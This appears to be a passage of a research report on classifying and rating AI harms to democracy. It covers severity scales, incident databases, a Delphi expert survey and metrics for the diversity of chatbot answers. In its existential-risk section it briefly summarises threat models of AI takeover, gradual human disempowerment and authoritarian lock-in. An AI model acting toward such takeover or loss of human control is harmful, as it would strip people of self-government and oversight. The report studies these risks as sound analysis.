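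Competition might push companies toward more varied models, since scientists will pay for new ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but expect the pressure to be weak in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people often prefer safe and consistent wording.

The loop model handles the narrowing case very well, because that case is almost exactly what the draft means by belief homogenization. The model fits the election case less well. The closest category is epistemic flood, in which the harm comes from the burden of checking claims, but the invented consultancy changed the result by persuading people not to vote. A taxonomy built on the loop should therefore add a category for manipulation, such as AIRD's subversion of autonomy.

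### Sorting by how the harm develops

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions. The table applies them to the two test cases.

| Dimension | Question | Election case | Narrowing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did someone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Did the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful? | Succeeded | Succeeded |
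| Entity | Did humans, AI or both cause it? | Humans, using AI | Both |
| Polarity | Did one agent cause it, or many interacting? | One | Many |
| Linearity | Is the causal chain direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Direct | Feedback, if models learn from AI-written text |
| Reach | Does it affect outsiders? | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of one? | Direct | Consequence of similar drafts |

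The remedy depends on the answers. For intentional harms, Chin recommends identity checks on customers and detection of misuse. For unintentional ones, Chin recommends better accountability and analysis of failures. Identity checks might have caught the consultancy, but everyone in the narrowing case would have passed them.

The ratings depend heavily on judgment. Chin at one point rates gradual loss of control as "variable" in both competency and order, but the paper's summary table rates it "competent" and "first-order". Different regulators will probably also reach different ratings, so they should record their reasons as well.

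These dimensions do not show how a harm grows, but three other models do. All three are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, while accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken a society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 weakened by manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, lost jobs and violated rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and distrust makes a coordinated response impossible. The damage in this scenario builds slowly but the catastrophe is still sudden, and harm to democracy matters because it leaves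 society less able to withstand the shock.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't depend on such a trigger. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. In culture, this dependence protects people because ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going.

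As AI takes over human roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Protecting one system is difficult because the others put pressure on it. If a state tried to preserve human jobs, for example, companies enriched by automation could use their money to change the policy. People might end up prosperous but with little influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, or unable to meet even their basic needs, which they call absolute disempowerment. In this model, the loss of self-government is a central part of the catastrophe.

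In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a path in which AI causes several distinct harms that make one another much worse and together could cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. For example, if disinformation alone did 10 units of harm and cyberattacks alone did 20, the two together would do far more than 30. Harms can compound in this way because some reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality causes unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and the rich can protect themselves from problems they have the power to fix. Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and argues only that this path is plausible enough to deserve study.

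The same narrowed debate could therefore weaken a society before a shock, be part of a wider loss of control, or make other harms worse. If these pathways were categories, most democratic harms would belong in all of them, so it makes more sense to record the pathway as a note on an entry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes things worse, when societies also notice what is happening and people organize and fight back. The criticism goes slightly too far, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit et al. discuss why people might fail to coordinate. But neither model includes much about when resistance succeeds. An entry should therefore include what might stop a harm as well as what drives it.

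### A procedure for classifying a case

The approaches work best together. An assessor can use the stage of the loop to locate the damage, the democratic value to explain why it is damage, and the pathway to describe how it might grow. The assessor can combine them in five steps.

1. Choose the unit. An entry could be one campaign, one deployed system, or one channel of participation over a stated period. Counting individual messages would make a large but ineffective campaign look worse than a small one that changed an election.
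2. Separate cause from harm. The hazard and the damage go in different fields. If nobody has shown the damage yet, the entry should call it possible and state how far up the evidence ladder the findings reach. For a diffuse harm, the field for the event may stay empty.
3. Record intent separately for the act and the harm. Someone who uses a chatbot to write to a minister intends to send the letter but doesn't intend to make public debate more uniform.
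4. Decide how to treat overlaps. Mentxaka and colleagues give each case a primary label for its dominant effect and secondary labels for the others. People will disagree about which effect is dominant, so a stricter rule is to give the primary label to the earliest democratic harm in the causal chain. Totals should count only primary labels, which avoids the double counting that the MIT Repository invites.
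5. Name who could act. This may be someone who did nothing wrong.

Three cases, the first of them real, show how this works. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, robocalls using an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters. The calls urged them to "save their vote" for November and appeared to come from a local Democratic official's number.

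The second case adapts an example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. An agency asks for public comments and verifies everyone's identity. Nearly all commenters use AI to write up views they really hold. No one does anything wrong or makes a false statement, but the agency's staff have always treated a long, well-argued comment as a sign that the writer cares and knows about the issue. That assumption is no longer safe, so they may misjudge what the public wants.

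In the third case, based on an example from Mentxaka and colleagues, a welfare agency uses AI to help decide claims. Decisions come faster, but claimants who are rejected can't find out why.

| | Robocalls | AI-written comments | Welfare claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One campaign | One consultation | One system over a year |
| Cause | Cloned voice and faked caller ID | Polished text now takes little effort | Decisions that nobody can reconstruct |
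| Harm | Voters misled; lost votes possible | Agency may misread public demand | Claimants cannot contest decisions |
| Intent | Act and harm intended | Act intended, harm not | Act intended, harm probably not |
| Stage | Input | Link between input and processing | Feedback |
| Primary label | Subversion of autonomy | Misread participation (new) | Unauditable authority |
| Secondary labels | Epistemic flood, erosion of trust | Belief homogenization, if comments converge | Unfairness, power asymmetries |
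| Possible benefit | None | Accessibility | Efficiency |
| Who could act | Voice-cloning and phone companies, election officials | The agency | The agency, courts, the system's supplier |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the robocalls to illustrate epistemic flood, because officials had to trace the calls in a multistate investigation. This report labels the robocalls primarily as deception because the deception came before that burden on officials.

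The comments need a new label because "congested bureaucracy" describes a failure caused by too many submissions, and an agency can misread even a manageable number. It is also unclear whether the change is harmful on balance, since writing skill was never a fair measure of how much someone cared, and people who write badly may now get a better hearing. The entry should therefore say "possible harm" until someone shows that the agency's decisions got worse. The AI companies can do little about this, but the agency could ask people to vote on short statements or consult a randomly selected panel.

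In the welfare case, a wrong rejection harms one person, and existing rules on discrimination and administrative errors may cover it. The democratic harm begins when claimants lose the means to challenge such errors. Mentxaka and colleagues mention this loss in their version of the case but label the risks only as unfairness and power asymmetries, so the loop model adds a label for it.

### Whether to call these harms catastrophic

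A harm does not need to be catastrophic to have its own category, but laws and company frameworks often reserve their strictest duties for catastrophic risks. Researchers disagree about what "catastrophic" means. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes slow harms. Chin's definition includes severe disruption of the global social and political order as well as millions of deaths, so a democratic harm could meet it without killing anyone. Damage to one country's democracy, however, would probably not be global enough.

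One objection is that the word becomes useless if it covers everything from a pandemic to a dull public debate. Another is that societies have broken down many times without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But this shows only that damage can spread fast, and a catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's sense must also be permanent.

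Calling these harms catastrophic could also politicize safety work. People of all parties want to keep terrorists from making pathogens, but they disagree about whether a particular election or court reform damaged democracy. A safety team that appeared to take sides could lose the cooperation it needs for its work on pathogens. Assessors can reduce this problem by fixing their criteria in advance and choosing ones that don't depend on who benefits, such as the number of eligible voters removed from the rolls. They can't eliminate it, because people with different theories of democracy count different things as harms.

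Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that safety work already depends on politics, since institutions have to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. This gives safety researchers a good reason to care about those institutions, but it doesn't show that damage to the institutions is catastrophic.

The word also increases the danger of giving governments control over speech, because governments claim wider powers in an emergency. Taiwan offers a partial answer. In 2024, after deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures had spread on social media, 447 randomly selected citizens discussed what to do. They proposed making platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, requiring labels on unsigned advertisements and slowing down services that did not comply, none of which would require officials to judge anyone's opinions. The resulting law passed with support from several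 parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. However, impersonation is easy to target because someone is clearly doing something wrong, while the narrowing case involves no such conduct to regulate.

The warning can also do harm if people believe it. Jedlička discusses self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Telling citizens that AI is destroying their democracy might similarly lead some to stop voting or to reject election results they would otherwise accept.

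The better arguments for using the word are about whether a society can recover. Kulveit and colleagues note that even brutal regimes have needed people to work and fight for them. This left people with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI removed the need for people, it could remove both limits and make the loss of influence irreversible.

A related concern is lock-in, where those who gain power use it to keep power. Bales describes how autocrats could combine surveillance and autonomous armies with disinformation that keeps their opponents from organizing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that in the past, people who lost power in one area could often use their power in another to push back. When wealthy elites captured a government, for example, the threat of mass unrest could restore some balance. But AI could weaken citizens' economic,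 ideological, political and military leverage all at once.

A society may also lose its ability to correct its errors. A country with free elections, independent courts and an open press can repeal a bad law, including one about AI. Once those institutions stop working, later mistakes are harder to notice and undo.

Optimists reply that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet without a central plan. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that AI may leave less time to adapt and may damage the institutions that would have to adapt. History is still relevant evidence, since many dictatorships have fallen and nobody has yet observed a permanent loss of self-government caused by AI. The arguments from irreversibility and lock-in show that permanent harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

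These arguments support calling a democratic harm catastrophic only if it disables, on a very large scale, the means of correcting it. The robocalls do not qualify, since investigators could trace them and voters could vote again in November. The welfare system does not qualify while a court can still order the agency to explain itself. The narrowing case is harder to judge because old books and archives would still contain the missing arguments, but people would have to realise that something was missing before they looked for it.

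## Rate severity when there are no deaths to count

Most harms to democracy leave a society able to correct them, so an assessor also needs levels below catastrophe. A severity scale is an ordered set of levels, each with an example for comparison. When a harm kills people or costs money, the levels can be ranges of numbers. For a misled electorate, whoever writes the scale has to describe each level in words, and the wording largely determines the ratings.

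### From types of harm to levels of harm

Several scales build on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) says an AI harm has four elements: an entity that suffers, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link exists if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. There was such a link when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software was slow to recognise the pedestrian. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not count as a case of AI harm, because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check.

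Hoffmann and Frase then divide harms into tangible ones, which outsiders can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which they usually can't. A broken arm is tangible, while damage to democratic norms, privacy violations and biased treatment are intangible. Across about 100 incidents, CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, which some people would call a nuisance and others a harm to the referee.

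This division is based on how easily people can verify a harm, not on how bad the harm is. It is also rough, because officials can count the eligible voters struck off a roll more exactly than they can value most property damage, yet the framework would class the voters' loss as intangible.

CSET left severity to future work. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added a severity scale for ten categories based on CSET's. A language model reads the reports of an incident and lists the harms, then in a second request rates their severity using only a structured summary. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. These errors were more common in categories that depend on descriptions than on numbers.

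### The democratic norms column

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland adapted this scale for a survey of 272 experts (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The experts rated 24 risks on a rubric with five levels and ten columns, one for each area of harm. The table shows the full column for democratic norms beside the columns for physical harm and financial loss.

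| Level | Democratic norms | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No impact, or minor violations such as slight irregularities and limited misinformation | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
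| 4. Severe | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | Over $100 billion |

Harms in the same row are rated equally severe, so the wording of each entry matters. Election interference is on the same level as a serious but nonfatal injury or a loss of at most $1 million. An authoritarian takeover can share a level with a company's loss of $100 million. The democratic column also gives no sizes, so a failed attempt to sway a town election and a successful attempt to change a national government both count as election interference, and a takeover is level 4 whether the country has one million people or one billion.

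The columns also overlap. Nationwide disinformation is an example of level 4 in the column for toxic or malicious content, but widespread misinformation campaigns are level 2 in the column for democratic norms, so the same campaign could get either rating.

### What the experts' answers mean

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over the five levels to show how severe they expected the harm to be by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

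The experts gave false information an average 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm without additional measures (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). They gave power centralization an 18.0% chance (12.1% to 24.8%), and 11% even with the practical measures.

All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Harms to public debate were not far behind, with 22.1% choosing disinformation and influence and 21.6% choosing loss of consensus reality.

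The 12.8% can include harms other than democratic collapse, because a risk could reach level 5 through any of the ten columns. An expert who thought that bad AI advice might cost the world $100 billion would also have put points there. "False information" covered only systems that mislead people inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation was a separate risk. None of the 24 risks closely matches the narrowing case, so we can't tell from the survey how severe the experts would consider it.

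Saeri and colleagues warn that the examples on a given level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is good evidence that people who work on AI risk take these harms seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely the harms are.

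The survey's averages, such as the mean severity of 3.44 out of 5 for false information, are also meaningful only if the steps between levels are equal. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, point out that levels like these rank harms but don't measure the distances between them. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has an 80% chance of causing level 2 harm and a 20% chance of causing level 5. Their means are 3.0 and 2.6, so the first looks worse. Measured in deaths, however, the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second has a 20% chance of killing more than a million.

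### What incident counts miss

Records of actual harm are an alternative to expert opinion, but they leave out some harms. The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly news stories, of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident. The Tracker now has 13 categories of harm, including a new one called Epistemic Harm. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, the Tracker rates individual incidents and so does not capture diffuse harms. The new category can improve the record of a fake news story, but the narrowing case would never enter the database.

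The existing entries reflect this limit. The June 2026 version that Giudici and colleagues analysed had 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors accounted for 567 of them, while 24 fell under socioeconomic and environmental harms, the domain that includes power centralization and cultural homogenization. This difference may depend more on what journalists can report than on what AI does.

One response is to treat such counts as minimums, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does when it estimates trends in harm. A minimum is useful for injuries from self-driving cars, since the recorded number will probably rise if the roads get more dangerous. For the narrowing case, the minimum would be zero at both the start and the end of the decade, so it would show no trend.

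Reports from the public won't fill this gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that companies may be unable to detect diffuse harms, which then come to light only if the people affected report them. But someone who has never heard an argument doesn't know to report its absence. The paper also lists basic open questions, such as when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model spreads over many people.

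A recorded harm may still not get a regulator's attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden events with an identifiable cause. They also flagged a cluster of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence, partly because assessors could group incidents that shared a root cause.

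Gradual harms were harder to rate. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions", meaning continuing harms to large populations with no clear start or finish, such as the slow erosion of information integrity. A rule that triggers a response whenever such a harm is present would trigger one constantly, but without such a rule nobody would respond.

Their solution comes from finance, where banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances.

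This approach could work for a narrowing debate, but only with a fixed baseline. Losing half of all distinct arguments over ten years means losing about 6.7% a year. A regulator that tolerated falls of up to 10% and compared each year with the one before would never find a fall above its limit. If it compared each year with the first instead, it would find one in the second year, when the total fall reached 13%.

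Company filings are another possible source of evidence, because US law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false outputs, but for only 2% of social system harms (disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power).

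One of the undisclosed cases is close to a loss of epistemic diversity. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The harm could be dated and measured, and its victims could be identified, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed 1% of social system harms in advance. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the figure was 29%, a difference too large to be chance. They suggest that companies disclose a harm once someone can make them pay for it, and that harm to the public rarely gives any one person a claim. Their sample leaves out privately held developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

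### Rating the robocalls and the narrowing case

The Delphi rubric works reasonably well for the New Hampshire robocalls. The fake Biden calls were election interference, which is level 2. Level 3 seems too high because, although the calls were meant to suppress votes, one burst before one state's primary is hardly systematic. The calls are also level 2 in the column for toxic or malicious content, as misinformation that affected thousands of people.

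The invented election case gets the same rating under democratic norms, even though it changed who governed a country. The scale handles the narrowing case worse. That case involves no election interference, misinformation or voter suppression, so a literal reader would put it at level 1, while a generous reader might decide that it undermines democratic institutions and choose level 3. The scale is at fault here, because two careful people can agree on all the facts and still choose ratings two levels apart.

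An alternative is to rate four properties separately.

Reach is the share of people entitled to a say in a decision who lost some of that say because of the harm. If the harm changed the result of a vote, it reached everyone who could vote. Duration is how long the loss lasts, compared with the time until the next election.

Reversibility is how far people can repair the damage. Gomez and colleagues separate containing a harm, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society. This distinction is useful because the first three can succeed while the last fails. Damage to error correction is how far the harm has weakened the ability of elections, courts, legislatures, the press and independent researchers to detect and undo mistakes.

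| Level | Reach | Duration | Reversibility | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Days or weeks | Stopping the cause ends the harm | All channels work |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | Until the next election | A known remedy exists, such as a new vote | One channel is weaker |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | Beyond the next election | Repair takes years and may be incomplete | Several channels are weaker |
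| 4 | Over 50% | No foreseeable end | No known remedy | No channel works independently |

Nobody has tested these cut-offs, and an assessor might reasonably move them. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms are a precedent for the general approach. According to Gomez and colleagues, the rules set separate thresholds for the share of customers affected (10%), the length of the disruption (24 hours), the number of countries and the cost.

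| Case | Reach | Duration | Reversibility | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalls | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Election case | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Narrowing case | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

The robocalls reached a few percent of New Hampshire's voters, and fewer must have stayed home because of them. The deception lasted days, and there is no sign that it changed the result. Error correction worked, because investigators traced the calls, although only a new primary could have restored any lost votes.

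In the election case, the wrong party governs until the next election unless a court orders a new vote. Error correction might score 2, because the winners may gain some influence over the courts or the public broadcaster.

The narrowing case has already lasted ten years and affects a debate that everyone shares. Reviving the missing arguments from the archives would take years. Opposition parties and journalists can still object to a bad law, but less effectively if they draft their objections with the same chatbots as the government. How much less effectively is an empirical question, so the last rating is a range.

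The narrowing case rates higher than the robocalls on every property here, but lower on a literal reading of the Delphi rubric. The rankings differ partly because the properties chosen favour slow and widespread harms, and partly because the ratings depend on a theory of democracy. A minimalist, who thinks democracy requires little more than competitive elections, would say that nobody in the narrowing case lost a vote and would rate its reach at 1.

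The four ratings also omit depth, or how much each person loses. If everyone's letters to parliament opened with the same greeting for ten years, reach would be 4 and duration 3, although nobody would have lost anything important. Assessors therefore have to establish that there is a harm before they rate it. They also shouldn't add the ratings, because a sum would treat the steps between levels as equal and let wide reach outweigh a working court.

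A fixed rule is most useful at the top of the scale. On these ratings, a democratic harm counts as catastrophic if it scores 4 on error correction and at least 3 on reach. None of the three cases meets this test.

### The Incident Severity Score

Sahoo and Chhawacharia do want a single number. Their Incident Severity Score starts from four attributes, each between 0 and 1: impact (I), the magnitude of the democratic harm; exploitability (E), how easily malicious people could exploit the system; replicability (R), how widely others could repeat the incident; and exposure (X), how much of the population it affects. Stakeholders choose weights a, b, c and d that add up to 1. There are two versions of the score:

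linear score = aI + bE + cR + dX

multiplicative score = 1 − (1 − I)^a (1 − E)^b (1 − R)^c (1 − X)^d

Sahoo and Chhawacharia recommend the linear version when the attributes contribute independently, and the multiplicative one when they make each other worse.

Suppose an assessor gives the robocalls 0.3 for impact, 0.8 for exploitability, 0.8 for replicability and 0.1 for exposure. With equal weights, the linear score is 0.50 and the multiplicative score is 0.60. The threshold for a regulatory review is 0.5, so both scores would reach it. But other weights can change the result, even if everyone accepts the same four ratings. A group that gives impact a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each would get a linear score of 0.38, which is too low for a review. A security agency that gives exploitability and replicability 0.4 each, and the others 0.1 each, would get 0.68, which is high enough.

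The multiplicative formula has a worse problem with diffuse harms. If a harm affects everyone, exposure is 1, the last bracket is zero, and the score is 1 regardless of the impact. The narrowing case and the identical greetings would both get the highest possible score.

The linear formula tends instead to score harms too low. Nobody exploits anything in the narrowing case, so its exploitability might be zero, which lowers the score even though the public has lost just as much. Exploitability and replicability describe the hazard, so including them in a severity score mixes how bad a harm was with how likely it is to happen again.

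The rule for triggering a response also has a flaw. Read literally, the formula depends on the share of past incidents that scored above a threshold. An emergency response initially requires at least 1% of them to have scored 0.8 or more, so an unprecedented harm could score 1 without triggering any response. Elsewhere, Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose suspending a system when its own score exceeds 0.8, which makes more sense.

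They also describe a more elaborate version that learns its weights from past incidents with known severity. Someone would have to rate those incidents first, and slow harms would be missing from the data. They plan to test the score on cases already recognised as scandals, such as Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data in elections, so success would not show that it works for a harm nobody has noticed.

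### Whether unlike harms can share one scale

Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that combining different people's judgments into one number is political. They argue that weights people can see and dispute are better than hidden ones, and that a high score should start a public discussion instead of settling it. This is a good argument for a common scale, because a government with one budget for AI risks has to choose between protecting elections and preventing injuries with or without a scale, and having one makes the choice more open.

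But the existing scale was not designed for that choice. Mylius meant the levels only for comparing harms within one category, and explicitly did not claim that a level means the same thing in different categories. The Delphi survey then used an adapted version to compare risks that cause different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues defend this by saying they needed a rubric and chose the best one they could find. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on which examples belong together.

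Measuring every harm in deaths would provide a common unit, but it would leave out the harm of losing democracy itself. Dictatorships start wars and cause famines, so researchers could in principle estimate the deaths that follow from a loss of democracy. By that measure, though, a competent dictator who kept everyone safe and fed would have done no harm. Measuring a stolen election by its economic damage has the same fault.

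People can compare some harms without a common unit. Almost everyone would agree that an authoritarian takeover is worse than a broken wrist. Closer cases are harder, such as whether one stolen national election is worse than 50 deaths. More data about elections or deaths will not settle that question, because people weigh the two harms differently.

Keeping the columns separate, with a threshold for each, avoids the single number but still requires comparing different kinds of harm. A regulator that responds to anything at level 4 treats an authoritarian takeover and a $100 million loss as equally deserving of a response. Separate columns also miss harms that are moderately bad in several ways at once. Gomez and colleagues rated a flood of sexualised deepfakes and the psychological harm linked to chatbots. Both reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale had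 no way to combine the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that such thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse ones.

Regulators could at least publish the comparisons that their thresholds imply. They could also ask a randomly selected panel of citizens to compare harms in pairs, such as a stolen election and 50 deaths, or a takeover and a $10 billion loss. A common scale could rank two harms with some confidence if nearly all the panellists agreed about them, but should leave them unranked if the panel split evenly.

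## Measure the diversity of what AI systems say

The narrowing case assumed that public debate had lost half of its distinct arguments, but in practice someone would have to count them. It is easiest to start with the AI systems, because a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and see how much its answers vary. The results belong on the first step of the evidence ladder.

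### From questions to groups of claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models with a procedure that would suit most studies of this kind.

1. Choose the questions. They picked 155 topics, some general (nuclear weapons, free speech) and some about people and events in 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay.
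2. Sample the answers. The models answered with settings that let their wording vary, which produced 1.7 million answers.
3. Break the answers into claims. Another language model read three sentences at a time and listed the claims in them, about 70 million in all.
4. Group claims that mean the same. Two claims belong together if each follows from the other. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another made these decisions.
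5. Compute diversity from the sizes of the groups.
6. Compare the result with a baseline, in this case the top 40 Google results for each topic.

Someone studying a pension reform might group framings instead of claims, but the steps would be the same.

The fourth step causes the most problems. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the claims they left out of a group should have been in it. Each missed match counts one claim as two, which inflates measured diversity. Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute numbers because the error affects every model. However, it will raise the score more for a model that rephrases itself more.

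### Entropy and effective numbers

Suppose a chatbot frames the pension reform in four ways: fairness between generations, cost to the state, the health of manual workers, and freedom to choose when to retire. Let p be each framing's share of the answers. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain an observer would be about the framing of the next answer. It is zero if every answer has the same framing, and highest if all four framings are equally common.

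Entropy is awkward to interpret because it is logarithmic. Going from four equally common framings to eight doubles the variety but raises entropy by only half. Ecologists, who had the same problem with counting species, use Hill numbers instead:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher order q gives rare framings less weight. At q = 0, the formula counts the framings regardless of their shares. It is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches e^H, the exponential of the entropy. At q = 2 it gives 1/Σp², the Simpson form, where Σp² is the chance that two random answers share a framing. Every Hill number is an effective number, meaning how many equally common framings would be as diverse as the observed mix.

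| Measure | Four framings at 25% each | 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Hill number, order 0 (count) | 4 | 4 |
| Hill number, order 1 (entropy) | 4 | about 2.6 |
| Hill number, order 2 (Simpson) | 4 | about 1.9 |

All four framings are still present in the second mix, so it is fair to say both that no framing has disappeared and that diversity has fallen by half. Order 0 is the right measure if the worry is that an argument will vanish, and order 2 if the worry is that most people will hear only the dominant one. A careful study would report diversity at several orders, along with the share of the most common framing.

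Sample size can also distort the comparison. In ten answers from the second mix, a framing with a 10% share has a 35% chance of not appearing. Small samples miss rare claims, and the more rare claims a model makes, the more this lowers its score. Wright and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each sample's coverage, which is the share of a model's claims that belong to groups found in the sample. If a fifth of the claims in a large sample appear only once, coverage is roughly 80%. They then discarded claims at random until the models' samples had equal coverage, and computed the Hill number of order 1.

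Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two claims are the same. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure of the same name that uses degrees of similarity instead. The researcher scores the similarity of every pair among n answers, usually from 0 to 1, arranges the scores in an n-by-n table, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues (numbers that show how many independent directions of variation it contains). The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues. It is 1 if all answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of different orders, which give rare items more or less weight, as Hill numbers do.

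### Diversity within one system and between systems

A person who uses one chatbot sees only the variety in that system's answers, while a country receives the mix from all its chatbots. Suppose two countries each have four equally popular chatbots. In the first, every chatbot gives all four pension framings equally often, so each has an effective number of 4, and so does the pool of all their answers. In the second, each chatbot always gives one framing and no two give the same one, so each has an effective number of 1, but the pool still has 4. Citizens of the second country who use one chatbot hear only one framing from it, but they can hear the others from neighbours who use different ones.

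Dividing the pool's effective number by the average for a single system gives the effective number of different systems, which is 1 in the first country and 4 in the second. The pool's effective number also depends on how many people use each system. If one of the second country's chatbots grows to 70% of users and the others keep 10% each, the public receives the 70/10/10/10 mix, and the pool's effective number falls from 4 to 2.6 even though no chatbot has changed.

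### Arguments and answers that models leave out

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied subjects closer to politics in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, then answered the same questions. An AI judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments substantially overlapped. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of those decisions.

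Their measure, the unique rate, is the share of a group's arguments expected to have no match within a sample of that group, with samples of equal size for every group. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. If a random sample of five human writers includes one of these two, there is a 50% chance that the other is missing, so their argument counts as half unique. All five models made this argument, so for them it was not unique. One person, but no model, argued that rituals of purification are a search for the sacred.

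In the Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the longer essays, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. When human and AI essays in the Times debates shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training data, but the gap in main arguments remained in six forums published between May 2025 and February 2026.

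Kim and colleagues sampled several answers from each model but then chose one representative argument per model, which removes the variety within each system. The 3.4% therefore shows that five companies' typical answers resemble one another, not that any one model always argues the same way.

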